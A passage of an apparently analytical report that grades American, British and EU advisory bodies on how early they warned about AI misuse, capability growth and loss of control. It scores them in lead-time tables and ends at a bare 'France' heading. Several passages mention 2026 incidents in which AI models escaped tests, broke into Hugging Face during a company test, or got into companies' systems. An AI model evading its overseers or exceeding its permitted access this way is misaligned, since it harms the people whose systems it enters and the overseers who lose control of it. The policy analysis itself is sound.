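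The committee put off generative AI until its second and third years, but promised to bring in experts and consider ways to work faster. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, a committee member, wrote separately that technology and democratic decisions usually move at very different speeds, and that she hoped the committee could publish what it learned as it went.

The committee recommended an AI Research and Innovation Observatory, a government unit that would monitor the frontier of research inside and outside the United States and identify areas of "dramatic progress". This was close to what the White House had recommended in 2016. The observatory would have had to report only once every three years, though "ideally, more frequently". Given how quickly METR's time horizons have grown, reports three years apart would have been too infrequent to keep officials current.

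Four members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, published their own joint statement. They wanted the committee to start from civil and human rights, and complained that the report neglected AI in criminal justice and the treatment of low-wage workers. They also wanted the public to see where members disagreed. None of their requests concerned loss of control, so the main published dissent pushed the committee towards harms that were already happening.

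### October 2023

On 3 August 2023 NAIAC's working group on AI's future held a public hearing about risk, and in October the committee published *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023). The paper contains the committee's best warning, which is a fair description of what went wrong in the summer of 2026: as AI systems become more sophisticated, they may "devise means to bypass the very protocols put in place to oversee" them, because an AI might interpret a safety measure differently from its designers or find a loophole.

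It arguably counts as a specific warning, since it describes the kind of system and how it could fail, although a stricter grader would object that it never names the harm. It came 33 months before OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 but five months after the extinction statement, which makes it late. NAIAC had also published two explanatory papers, in July and August 2023, on regulation and on foundation models. If either contained a specific warning, the committee's rating would change from late to level.

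The evidence behind the warning was poor. Its footnote cites a newspaper article about researchers getting past chatbots' safety controls, not about AI doing so. The committee cited a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics for the claim that AI might act in ways its developers did not understand. The two Senate witnesses it cited on remedies, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were much better sources, but senators had already heard them in July. Government readers would have learned little from the paper that Congress did not already know.

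NAIAC also listed remedies suggested by experts, including "kill switches", licences for some systems, and classified research on accidental loss of control. It did not adopt them as recommendations.

In the same month, the committee published a two-sentence statement, NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). It said that arguments about existential risk should not distract from existing risks or crowd out AI's benefits. That is a legitimate view about priorities. But the longer paper treated existential risk as a serious if uncertain possibility, and an official who read only the statement would have thought NAIAC considered the subject a distraction.

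The committee was much more definite about misuse. NAIAC's *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023), published 11 months after ChatGPT's release, dealt with models that are less advanced than the newest ones but easier to get, including openly released ones. The committee warned that people could use such models to learn how to make a chemical weapon or a new computer virus. It asked NIST to work with outside groups on tools and environments for testing open models, and asked the administration to encourage companies to extend their voluntary safety commitments to older systems. The paper took no position on whether AI itself might threaten humanity.

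The subject was a useful choice because most official attention that autumn was on the newest models. The paper also explains that open models are hard to test because users can modify them, which leaves testers with no single version to assess. It admits that the risks were a "known unknown" to policy-makers and to everyone outside a few companies, because companies kept most of their test results to themselves. The committee's members then included senior people from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and a co-founder of Anthropic. They served as individuals and presumably could not share their employers' confidential results, so the committee had the conflicts of interest that come with industry members but not much of the inside information.

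### "Largely speculative"

NAIAC returned to the subject in *AI Safety* (2024), dated May, after two expert panels on 5 March 2024. The committee found that evidence for catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative". It advised the new US AI Safety Institute at NIST, the forerunner of CAISI, to treat safety as a broad field that covers bias, misuse and organisational failures as well as frontier models. It also asked the government to fund research on measuring AI risks.

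The case for breadth was solid. One study the committee cited found that 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, while the rest looked at how people use it or how it affects society. Accidents such as Chernobyl were caused as much by organisations as by equipment. The 2026 escapes fit that argument quite well, because Anthropic's incidents involved both a misconfigured test and a reckless model.

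"Speculative" was also a fair description of the published evidence in early 2024. The problem is that the committee asked for more research in general without setting a review trigger that specified what evidence would change its mind. The paper attributes concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers to "the community concerned with AI safety", a step back from the plain warning of the previous October.

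The committee's last known advice was NAIAC (2025), a paper for the new administration that members approved that January. Nine of its ten focus areas concern subjects such as jobs, education, health and small businesses. In the tenth, on governance, the committee asked the administration to publish guidelines for evaluating model security and to increase funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). These were sound recommendations about testing, but Akin Gump's summary does not tie them to any of the three risks. The recommendations came 20 months after the extinction statement and 18 months before OpenAI's disclosure.

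### What the government did with NAIAC's advice

NAIAC credits the Biden administration's executive order of 30 October 2023 with putting many of its recommendations into practice, such as chief AI officers in federal agencies, a White House AI council and a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. If so, the government acted quickly, five months after the committee's first report.

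NAIAC probably deserves only part of the credit, however, because a separate task force published a plan for the research resource in January 2023 and NAIAC merely endorsed it. The committee's examples do not include the observatory, the proposal most relevant to keeping judgment current.

The government was ahead of its advisers on frontier safety. The order came out in the same month as the committee's papers on future risks and misuse, too soon for them to have shaped it much. NIST launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the committee's recommendation on how to run it followed in December, according to NIST's list of the committee's papers.

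In November 2023, 32 months before the July 2026 disclosures, the committee had also recommended monitoring new AI risks through reports of adverse events. This advice might have helped most if a national system had been collecting reports of small escapes before the large ones. By then the political support had gone. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on his first day back in office, eight days before NAIAC voted on its advice to him.

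Federal agencies can ignore binding instructions too. One executive order told agencies with regulatory powers to publish their plans for AI, and another required agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. According to the appendix to NAIAC's first report, 36 of 40 major agencies had not published the plans, and 13 of 23 large agencies known to use AI had not published the inventory. An advisory committee, which can only recommend, therefore has a poor chance of getting most agencies to act.

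### PCAST and the US-China commission

PCAST took up generative AI sooner than NAIAC, at least in name. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, it set up a working group on the subject under the physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao. Among other things, it asked the public how to detect and counter disinformation made with AI, which is a form of misuse.

The council's main AI report, *Supercharging Research*, instead covered how AI could help science meet global challenges. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that members considered it for approval on 23 April 2024. President Biden's October 2023 order had asked for a report on that subject within 180 days, so any warning about misuse or loss of control would have been a side issue.

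The current council, in place since March 2026, does not appear to have published a report as of early December. The White House science office released a long report on American research in July, according to ASME's *OSTP Report Outlines New Vision for the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2026), but officials, not the council, wrote it. The president has asked the council for a report on AI risks, which will come at least five months after OpenAI's disclosure.

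Congress created the US-China commission in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China, and the leaders of Congress choose its members. In its November 2024 report, the commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence.

The recommendation is hard to grade. It is specific and directed at Congress, but it would speed up AI, so it does not count as a recommendation against any of the three risks. It does count as a mention of the pace of capability, 54 months after the GPT-3 paper, because the commission took the arrival of general AI seriously enough to want a national programme. Someone who thinks the main danger is that China builds general AI first would score it much higher. Congress does not appear to have created the programme.

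### The scores

| Body and date | Risk | Grade | Lead time (months) | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 (officials) | Loss of control | Mention, set aside | +79 | Was itself government policy |
| Same | Pace | Recommendation | +43 | Monitoring incomplete by 2023 |
| JASON, January 2017 | Loss of control | Mention, dismissed | +76 | No public reply known |
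| Same | Pace | Recommendation, with a wrong forecast | +40 | No public reply known |
| NAIAC, May 2023 | Pace | Recommendation | −36 (12 months after it first met) | Not among its examples of adopted advice |
| Same | Misuse | Mention | −6 | None needed |
| PCAST, May 2023 | Misuse | Mention | −6 | None needed |
| NAIAC, October 2023 | Misuse | Recommendation | −11 | NIST's AI Safety Institute opened a month later, under a separate order |
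| NAIAC, October 2023 | Loss of control | Specific warning | −5 | None known |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Pace | Mention | −54 | No programme known |

### Affiliations, mandate or timing

JASON's record fits poorly with the idea that members' employers explained the results. If they did, the bodies with the fewest ties to AI companies should have given the earliest and strongest warnings. But JASON, whose members were scientists advising the Pentagon, played down the long-term risks more firmly than NAIAC ever did. It did so even though Stuart Russell, who was already warning about the control of advanced AI, had briefed the group on 6 July 2016, in the last of 17 briefings.

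NAIAC is a better place to look for such an effect. Of the 23 members listed in the May 2024 paper, 11 worked for companies that build or sell AI products and services, and another ran a software trade association. Four of the six members who helped prepare the paper came from companies: Salesforce, Microsoft, IBM and a start-up called Vera. But the committee attributed the word "speculative" to two academics, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed the extinction statement a year earlier, so industry as a whole was not trying to suppress discussion of the subject.

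Members' affiliations probably did influence how much attention each subject got. Advocates for workers or civil rights and companies that sell AI to other businesses disagree about a great deal, but both have reasons to want officials to concentrate on AI in everyday use. A text that all the members could sign was likely to be broad. Jack Clark of Anthropic, perhaps the member closest to frontier models, used his own page in the first report to argue for better measurement of AI systems and did not mention catastrophic risk there.

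Their mandates explain the work of PCAST and the US-China commission well. PCAST wrote about AI in science because the president asked it to, and the commission, whose subject was competition with China, saw general AI as a race. Mandates don't explain the work of JASON or NAIAC, because the Pentagon asked JASON directly about general AI and Congress put it on NAIAC's list of subjects. NAIAC had a dozen other subjects to cover, which made it easier to postpone that one.

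For NAIAC, timing is the most convincing explanation. It planned its first year before ChatGPT existed and kept to that plan. Once it took up risk, it worked quickly. The August 2023 hearing and the March 2024 panels both led to papers within about two months. If it had held the same hearing in January 2023, it could have published its warning in March, two months before the extinction statement. The delay was in changing the agenda, and a rule requiring a special meeting after a major model release would have removed most of it.

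The 2016 and 2017 reports came early enough, but they relied on expert consensus, which underestimated deep learning. The White House's list of milestones might have corrected this where more frequent meetings would not, since it identified developments that should make officials doubt the consensus. But the White House gave the job of watching for them to a subcommittee of officials, who were asked only to "consider" reporting to the public, though an outside body with a duty to publish would have been harder to forget.

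PCAST's report on AI risks will be a better test of how members' affiliations affect their advice than any of these cases, because the council's members have stakes in AI. If the report proposes limits that would hurt their own companies, affiliations matter less than the council's critics think.

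## The record in the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Council gave its earliest known advice on large language models in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and 31 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It saw the models mainly as something Britain needed to own. The Council never warned in its minutes or its two papers on these models that people might lose control of AI. By autumn 2023, the government was paying more attention to that danger than the Council had asked it to.

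The Council had less excuse than NAIAC for starting late, because it already existed when the GPT-3 paper came out. The lead times below use the same three reference dates as those for the American bodies.

### Nine sets of minutes

The phrase "language model" does not appear in the Council's minutes for nine meetings between September 2020 and June 2023.

The Council came closest to the subject on 17 September 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper, when officials presented a way of assessing "potentially dual-use AI technologies" (those with both civilian and military uses) and invited members to join a steering group. The chair suggested a security sub-group so that members could be "more front-footed", according to the minutes (AI Council, 2020). The later minutes mention neither group. On a generous reading, this could count as a mention of misuse 26 months before ChatGPT, but officials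 had raised the subject.

At its next meeting, that December, the Council discussed its roadmap, industrial strategy and automation in government (AI Council, 2020). The following May, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told members about plans for a new horizon-scanning unit. The minutes record only that members asked him questions (AI Council, 2021). The word "safe" appears once in the Council's September 2021 minutes, about AI in health and social care. In April 2022, members wanted the government to "create a risk appetite that will encourage innovation" (AI Council, 2022).

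The Council had members from the leading companies, but the rapid improvement of language models did not become an agenda item. Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind joined in March 2021 (AI Council, 2021) and attended all five minuted meetings from then until September 2022. Chris Bishop of Microsoft Research attended two of the seven minuted meetings up to September 2022. Either could presumably have told the Council how quickly the models were improving. Perhaps they did, but the minutes are short and name few speakers, so they may not have recorded it.

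Foundation models, the broader class that includes language models, first appear in the AI Council's minutes for 26 April 2023, because an official had come to describe the new Foundation Model Taskforce (AI Council, 2023). AI safety research became an item only at the last meeting, on 21 June 2023, when officials asked members where Britain should focus it. Members suggested connecting disciplines, raising public understanding, broadening intellectual property rights and, most relevantly, influencing AI technologies before companies release them (AI Council, 2023).

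A researcher who relied only on the minutes would date the Council's interest in these models four months too late, and would score the Council at −35 months on the pace of capability instead of −31. No minutes appear to be public for the months between September 2022 and April 2023, when the Council was writing its first advice on the models.

The Council's mandate probably explains part of its late start. A UK government page about it listed horizon scanning for new AI technologies among the Council's aims. But the first of the Council's three areas of focus was improving public understanding and "tackling negative perceptions", to boost confidence in AI. The other two were skills and data sharing. Members could still have raised an alarm, but this mandate gave them little reason to look for problems.

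### A capability first, then its dangers

In the December 2022 memo, the AI Council called the models' accuracy and convincingness a "gear-change in AI capabilities" and expected their performance to accelerate significantly. Most of the risks it described concerned falling behind. It warned that Britain might hand "the keys to a strategically significant technology" to overseas companies, and said the government needed to understand "the risks of doing nothing".

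In the memo, the Council also warned that the models could reproduce bias, give false information and mislead people who took them for human. It thought hostile states were probably already using them for disinformation and to engage British and allied personnel in chat rooms. It wrote that within two to five years attackers might have models that scan software for weaknesses and "generate code to exploit those vulnerabilities in real time".

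That last warning was right about misuse but not about loss of control. It covered December 2024 to December 2027, and the Hugging Face break-in came in July 2026. The Council expected hostile states to be the attackers and did not foresee that a model might carry out such an attack during a company's own test. The warning came a month after ChatGPT's release, so it was level with the technology.

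The Council then argued that if such threats emerged, a country would need its own cutting-edge model to defend itself. This may well be right about cybersecurity, but the memo gave ministers a plan to buy and build models and very little guidance on how to test or contain them.

Council members Neil Lawrence, Tabitha Goldstaub, Wendy Hall, Nick Jennings and Marc Warner wrote the fuller paper of April 2023. The AI Council added privacy, monopoly, job losses and harm to vulnerable groups to its list of concerns. It also told the government to scan for new developments and to be ready for "rapid discontinuities in AI capabilities". This counts as a recommendation on pace, and it came 35 months after the GPT-3 paper. The April 2023 paper does not discuss AI systems acting against their operators' intentions.

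The Council's most original idea was an "AI proving ground", modelled on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an American body from 1915 that later became part of NASA. By the Second World War the committee, which did not build aircraft itself, was testing each new one at its own site in Virginia before deployment. Test pilots and engineers there recreated and solved problems found in use. The Council wanted a national centre that would test private companies' AI models in much the same way.

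The aeronautics committee kept its expertise current by acquiring wind tunnels and becoming a laboratory. Britain did something similar with AI, but in separate organisations. The Council closed, and the Taskforce became a testing institute.

The AI Safety Institute opened seven months after the Council's paper and closely resembles the proposed proving ground, but there is no evidence that the paper led to it. The Council mainly wanted to find out whether models worked well enough for national priorities such as health and education, and to help British companies, whereas the institute concentrated on severe risks from the most advanced models.

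The government acted much faster on the Council's main request, announcing the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, three months after the memo. Hall later told the Lords that ministers had set up the Taskforce to consider whether Britain should develop its own language models, and that it had then "very much gone off on safety". The government changed the Taskforce's purpose within months, for reasons that had little to do with the Council's advice.

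The memo is probably also the private letter on language models that Hall declined to describe to the Lords in October 2023, since the Council's April paper calls the memo a "ministerial briefing". If so, ministers had the Council's warning about misuse one month after ChatGPT's release, and the public did not have it until at least eleven months after the release.

### Members on extreme risk

Days after the extinction statement of May 2023, Warner suggested that some powerful AI systems might eventually have to be banned. He wanted strong transparency and audit requirements and more built-in safety technology. The BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* reported that he also thought the next six to twelve months would need "sensible decisions". Digital Watch's *UK’s AI Council considers a ban of powerful AI systems* reported that the whole Council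 was discussing a ban, but Warner was speaking for himself, and nothing in the Council's minutes or papers supports that report.

In his lecture *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* that November, Warner (2023) again spoke of rapid change. He told his audience not to expect AI to fade as cryptocurrency had, because this was "simply the start".

Lawrence took nearly the opposite view in a June 2023 letter to the technology secretary. He backed the government's plan to rely on existing regulators while watching for new problems, and warned "against being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". He signed as a member of the AI Council and interim chair of the CDEI, so the letter carried more institutional weight than Warner's interview, but neither body appears to have adopted it as its own position.

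In October 2023 Lord Lipsey, a member of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, compared AI to a giant meteor, very unlikely to strike but catastrophic if it did, and asked Hall whether the government had ducked the remote possibility that AI would massacre the human race. "It is not going to do that, for starters," Hall answered, adding that people could rest assured about it for their lifetimes. She thought regulating facial recognition and dealing with deepfakes mattered more, and said the government was looking down a "tunnel" of safety and security.

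Lipsey had granted that the probability was low and was asking about the size of the harm. Hall disputed only the probability and gave no reason, though a moment later she called existential risks hypothetical, "possible though they are". Her argument about priorities was stronger, because facial recognition was a mature technology already in use and Britain had still not regulated it.

Hall had also changed her mind about AI regulation. The AI Council had helped officials develop the March 2023 white paper on the subject, which they wrote before ChatGPT came out. She still liked its principles, but she said the new models had "sharpened the need for more regulation rather than less" and wondered whether a specialist agency should coordinate the regulators.

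Warner, Lawrence and Hall attended the Council's last meeting, which took place three weeks after the extinction statement and had safety research on its agenda. Ministers would surely have found it useful to know that one adviser thought some systems might need to be banned and two thought the fear was exaggerated, but the minutes do not record the disagreement. A published dissent would also have stopped readers from mistaking one member's opinion for the Council's.

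### The CDEI's board

The terms of reference of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) required it to scan for opportunities and risks from AI, according to its *CDEI AI Barometer* (2020), published a month after the GPT-3 paper. The centre had consulted 120 panellists about five sectors. Their common worries were bias, systems that nobody could explain, and whether consent was meaningful. Panellists also raised cyberattacks in financial services, according to Mondaq's *The UK takes the temperature of AI opportunities, risks and governance*. That might count as a mention of misuse, 29 months early, but it is unclear whether they meant attacks carried out with AI or attacks on it.

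Asking people in each sector about the AI they use works well for finding present harms but poorly for spotting a general-purpose model that no sector has bought yet.

The published minutes of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board cover eight meetings from October 2021 to September 2023. At the first, small groups discussed "ecosystem risks" that the centre could help reduce, such as Britain's frequent failure to turn its research into products at scale. In 2022 the board advised on privacy technology, the cost of living and ways to measure the centre's impact. According to the centre, it also suggested borrowing assurance methods from nuclear power and cybersecurity. This approach would have suited frontier models well had it been applied to them.

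The board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation met for two hours on 7 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release, and the minutes do not mention language models. Language models first appear in the minutes of 20 June, when the board discussed a red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. That was about 37 months after the GPT-3 paper and seven months after ChatGPT's release. The minutes do not record any particular danger that worried members, and they contain no warning about misuse that could be checked against later events.

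Anthropic's Jack Clark attended the board's first five meetings and sent apologies for the last three, the only ones held after ChatGPT's release. No reason is recorded in the minutes. His absence meant the board lost its best source on frontier models when it most needed one.

At its final meeting, on 5 September 2023, the board questioned the term "AI safety". Staff explained that the term meant long-term risks from frontier AI in the context of the Frontier AI Taskforce and the coming AI Safety Summit. Members thought it was ambiguous and feared a divisive reaction to the summit's framing. They also worried that work on algorithmic transparency would lose staff to the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge", according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

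They had reason to worry. Jeremy Silver, who ran Digital Catapult, a government-backed technology centre, told the Lords a few weeks later that officials he worked with had left other projects to prepare for the summit. But the board had now met twice since the extinction statement, and the minutes show it discussing what to call the danger without saying whether it was real.

### Scientists and officials in autumn 2023

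In the same week, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced its own advisory board. The board included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI alignment, alongside senior security officials such as the head of GCHQ. Because it combines outside experts with officials, it falls between an outside advisory body and an interdepartmental committee.

The board does not appear to have published minutes or advice, so its lead times are unknown. It cannot have caused the government's turn towards frontier risk, because ministers chose its members after making that turn. They picked people who already took the danger seriously, just as the term of the CDEI board, which doubted the framing, was ending. This brought in much better technical knowledge of frontier models but left the government with fewer advisers likely to tell it that it was overreacting.

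The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023, days before the summit. The paper describes five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints and another in which a system becomes so capable that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. Officials judged that the evidence could not rule out an existential threat from badly controlled AI, but noted that many experts thought it very unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI would have to gain influence over something like weapons or financial systems and defeat people's attempts to stop it.

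That is enough detail to count as a specific warning about loss of control. British officials gave it five months after the extinction statement, in the same month as NAIAC's warning. The office had told the AI Council about its horizon-scanning plans 29 months earlier. Scenarios also handled expert disagreement better than the Council's minutes had, because officials could describe several futures without first agreeing on which was likely.

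### The British scores

| Body and date | Risk | Grade | Lead time (months) | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Council, September 2020 | Misuse | Borderline mention, raised by officials | +26 | Steering group planned; no later trace |
| AI Council, December 2022 | Pace | Mention | −31 | Taskforce announced three months later |
| Same | Misuse | Specific warning | −1 | None clearly tied to it |
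| AI Council, April 2023 | Pace | Recommendation | −35 | None clearly tied to it |
| Same | Misuse | Recommendation (testing, release protocols) | −5 | AI Safety Institute opened seven months later |
| AI Council, to June 2023 | Loss of control | None found | Closed soon after the reference date | – |
| CDEI board, to September 2023 | Misuse | None found | Language models first discussed at −7 | – |
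| Same | Loss of control | None found | Met twice after the reference date | – |
| Taskforce's advisory board, from September 2023 | All three | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Government Office for Science, October 2023 (officials) | Pace | Specific warning | −41 | Fed into the summit |
| Same | Misuse | Specific warning | −11 | Fed into the summit |
| Same | Loss of control | Specific warning | −5 | Fed into the summit |

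The Council's score on loss of control needs careful reading. The Council met only once between the extinction statement and its closure, so it could hardly have been more than a month late in raising the subject when it closed. A harsher criticism is that it did not raise the subject in about four years of meetings before the statement. But few committees anywhere had raised it by then, and the American bodies that did so in 2016 and 2017 mostly told officials not to worry.

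The Council did better than NAIAC on misuse. Its specific warning came ten months before NAIAC's recommendation on open models and was at least as precise. The most likely reason is that a small group of members drafted it quickly, outside the quarterly cycle, and sent it straight to a minister. But working this way also meant that outsiders could not read or challenge the advice while it mattered.

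### Who advises in 2026

Hall told the Lords in October 2023 that no independent advisory board was taking AI policy to the government. That same day, a minister, Viscount Camrose, told the Bishop of Oxford in a written answer that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would draw on a broader pool of expertise from across its own department (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). At least part of the replacement for outside advisers would therefore come from inside the department.

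Three years later, no UK-wide committee of outside experts with a general brief on AI appears to have taken the Council's place. Several bodies cover parts of the subject:

- The Welsh government has a Strategic AI Advisory Group, which met four times between July 2025 and March 2026. The Strategic AI Advisory Group (2025) took 90 days to publish its first minutes and 18 days to publish those of March 2026. A devolved government has little influence over frontier developers, however.
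- The Bank of England's AI Consortium meets quarterly to discuss AI in financial services, including its risks. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* (2025) describe it as a platform for "public-private engagement", so it is closer to a stakeholder forum than to a panel of independent experts.
- The government's 2025 panel on responsible AI and the AI Energy Council cover the subjects in their names.

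None of these focuses mainly on frontier AI, and none is known to have issued a warning about loss of control for which a lead time could be calculated.

The prime minister's advice on frontier AI comes mostly from people who work for him: the AI Security Institute, its vice-chair Jade Leung and the AI Taskforce in his office. They almost certainly know more about current models than the AI Council did. The institute's tests of Mythos gave ministers hard evidence on hacking, a subject on which the Council had offered a paragraph of informed guesswork.

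The UK government can reorganise its AI advisory bodies, and outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. Two British experts sit on the EU's standing independent panel, but that panel sends its alerts to the European Commission, not the UK government.

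## The record in the European Union and its member states

In December 2018, 53 months before the extinction statement of May 2023, experts advising the European Commission described how an AI that improves itself might lose its alignment with human values. Their final text, published less than four months after that description, reduced the subject to a footnote. Before 2023, neither the EU's permanent ethics group nor the Dutch, German and French councils seem to have come as close to a specific warning about loss of control.

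The lead times below use the same three reference dates as those for the American and British bodies.

### The ethics group in 2018

The European Group on Ethics (EGE), the EU's permanent ethics group, has advised the Commission since 1991, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 15 members adopted a statement on AI, *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, on 9 March 2018. They wrote mostly about self-driving cars, robotic weapons, trading software and bots that answer customers' calls.

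Several of the group's observations have held up. It wrote that people could no longer understand how the most powerful systems reached their results, that advanced capabilities were building up largely in private hands, and that systems already in use might do things their designers had not foreseen. The group wanted users to be able to intervene or shut a system down, and developers to test systems strictly before release. It also asked for special attention to the use of AI as a weapon, including in cybersecurity.

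That is enough to count as a mention of misuse, 56 months before ChatGPT, and a borderline mention of loss of control, 62 months before the extinction statement. The group did best on pace, warning that AI was advancing faster than anyone was finding answers to the questions it raised. It asked the Commission to begin work on a common legal and ethical framework and to check whether existing law was adequate. On a fairly generous reading, this counts as a recommendation, 26 months before the GPT-3 paper.

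The members also complained that public debate lacked an overview of the technologies likely to arrive in the next decade, which left a "blind spot" in regulation, but they did not provide an overview themselves. Their statement never mentions general AI or superintelligence. The closest it comes is a line about a Google project that reportedly built AI better and faster than people could, which they used to illustrate how opaque the technology had become.

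Part of the reason may be that the group put so much work into the word "autonomous", which it kept in quotation marks throughout. Autonomy in the moral sense means choosing one's own rules and goals, so the members argued that only people can have it and that moral responsibility can never pass to a machine. This is a sound basis for liability law, but it treats control as a question of who should answer for a system's actions, which is separate from whether anyone can stop it. The Gemini model that guessed its way into companies' systems in 2026 did so without autonomy in the moral sense.

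The Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI three months after the EGE's statement, too soon for the statement to have been the main cause. But the experts did build on it, citing its nine principles in their draft and then adopting a shorter list from an academic project that had merged those nine with 36 others.

### What the expert group removed

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018. One section listed "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, mass scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The experts admitted that they had not agreed on the section, called its last part, on longer-term concerns, "highly controversial", and asked the public for views on it.

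That last part of the draft said that all existing AI was specialised and needed skilled people to set its targets. But it argued that some longer-term scenarios combined a very low probability with very great harm, so it made sense to keep them in view and pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty. Its three examples were AI with conscious experience, AI that makes its own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision.

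A footnote explained the danger of the third. A general AI might design a more powerful successor, which might design another. Even if the original designers had carefully built in human values, nothing would guarantee that those goals survived. The note said that the danger did not apply to current systems, but that research in the area should meet safety conditions.

The footnote counts as a specific warning because it describes a kind of system and how it would fail, although a strict grader would object that it does not spell out the harm. Nearly eight years later, recursive self-improvement was on the agenda of the AI Act scientific panel's special meeting about the 2026 incidents.

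The experts had little time to settle their disagreement. The public consultation closed on 1 February 2019. According to slides by Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, the members met on 14 and 25 February and 18 and 19 March, and were due to deliver the guidelines on 20 March. On 19 March Metzinger listed general AI and artificial consciousness among the issues the guidelines left unsolved, and called the result "short-sighted".

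Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, interviewed members of the group and reported that the long-term section had disappeared completely. A footnote remained, stating that some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks and that "many others consider this unrealistic". The group therefore mentioned these risks 49 months early, but only in that footnote.

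The dispute over industry's influence on the group mostly concerned its "red lines", but the long-term section seems to have had different opponents. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. Academics and industry were not wholly separate, since Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on ethics. Still, the episode resembles one in 2024, when NAIAC relied on two academics in calling catastrophic risk "speculative".

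The opponents had a reasonable case. Metzinger himself thought the scenarios very unlikely, and the guidelines were meant to help companies with the AI they were already selling. The draft also grouped self-improving AI, a question of engineering and control, with machine consciousness, which is much harder to test or regulate. A reader who thought machine consciousness far-fetched could easily dismiss both. A separate paragraph on keeping control of systems that help to build their successors might have had a better chance.

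Metzinger later wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. That criticism is slightly unfair, given the footnote. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, having worked with him on passages that the group did not use.

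The Commission issued a communication about the guidelines on 8 April 2019, the day they came out, according to cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2019). The European Commission records that companies and other organisations then tried out the guidelines until December, and that the group presented a final checklist for developers in July 2020. GPT-3 had appeared two months earlier, 17 months after a draft in which general AI seemed to belong to "the very distant future".

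The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and had no rules specific to general-purpose models. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations. Nobody can show that keeping the deleted section would have changed the proposal, and its text was about self-improving AI, not language models. But officials who had read it in a final, agreed document would have had at least one official reason to ask how the law should treat an AI without a fixed purpose.

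### Three national councils

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy has advised on long-term questions of every kind since 1972 and has its own research staff. In November 2021 it published a report on AI. The report's central idea is that AI is a "system technology" like the steam engine, electricity or the combustion engine. Such technologies change the whole of society and cannot be managed one product at a time. The council set the government five tasks: dispel myths about AI, work out where AI is useful, involve the public, regulate AI and decide on the country's international position. It also recommended a coordination centre for AI with political backing.

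The council was right about how widely AI would be used. In 2021, many officials still treated AI as a collection of separate tools, and the comparison with electricity prepared them fairly well for its arrival in every ministry. The comparison is less useful on speed. Electricity took decades to spread, which gave governments time to learn about it, so a report based on that history encourages patience.

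Fears of machines that outgrow human control came up mainly under the first task, where they were set aside as one of the exaggerated images that distract people from present-day AI. This was 18 months before the extinction statement. The recommendation for a coordination centre came 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, and it can count as a recommendation on pace because the centre's purpose was to help government adapt.

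The cabinet replied in October 2022, eleven months after the report and shortly before ChatGPT's release, so it was responding to a report about the AI of 2021 just as the field was about to change. By September 2026 the Dutch government had gone much further than the council had asked. It published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The timing suggests a reaction to that summer's incidents rather than a late effect of the 2021 report.

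#### Germany

The German Ethics Council is an independent body set up by law in 2008, with 26 members and its own office. In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag asked it to examine the relationship between people and machines. The Council published its report 29 months later, on 20 March 2023, covering medicine, schools, public debate and public administration.

The council judged AI in each field by whether it extended or reduced people's scope to act and decide for themselves. It distinguished specialised AI from broader and general forms, and argued that none of these has reason in the human sense. It held that people must not hand over responsibility to machines, because machines do not understand, intend or answer for what they do.

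Like the EGE's argument five years earlier, the council's does more to protect people subject to automated decisions than to prepare a government for systems that are hard to stop. A reader could accept all of it and still not know whether an AI agent might evade its operators. The council has given no clear warning about loss of control to date, although its report came out only two months before the extinction statement. The report, published four months after ChatGPT's release, does mention misuse in its discussion of disinformation.

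ChatGPT appeared 25 months into the council's 29-month study, too late to redesign it. A shorter supplement on language models a few months later would have taken relatively little work. The law does not require the government to reply to the council's reports, so ministers had no fixed occasion to request a supplement.

#### France

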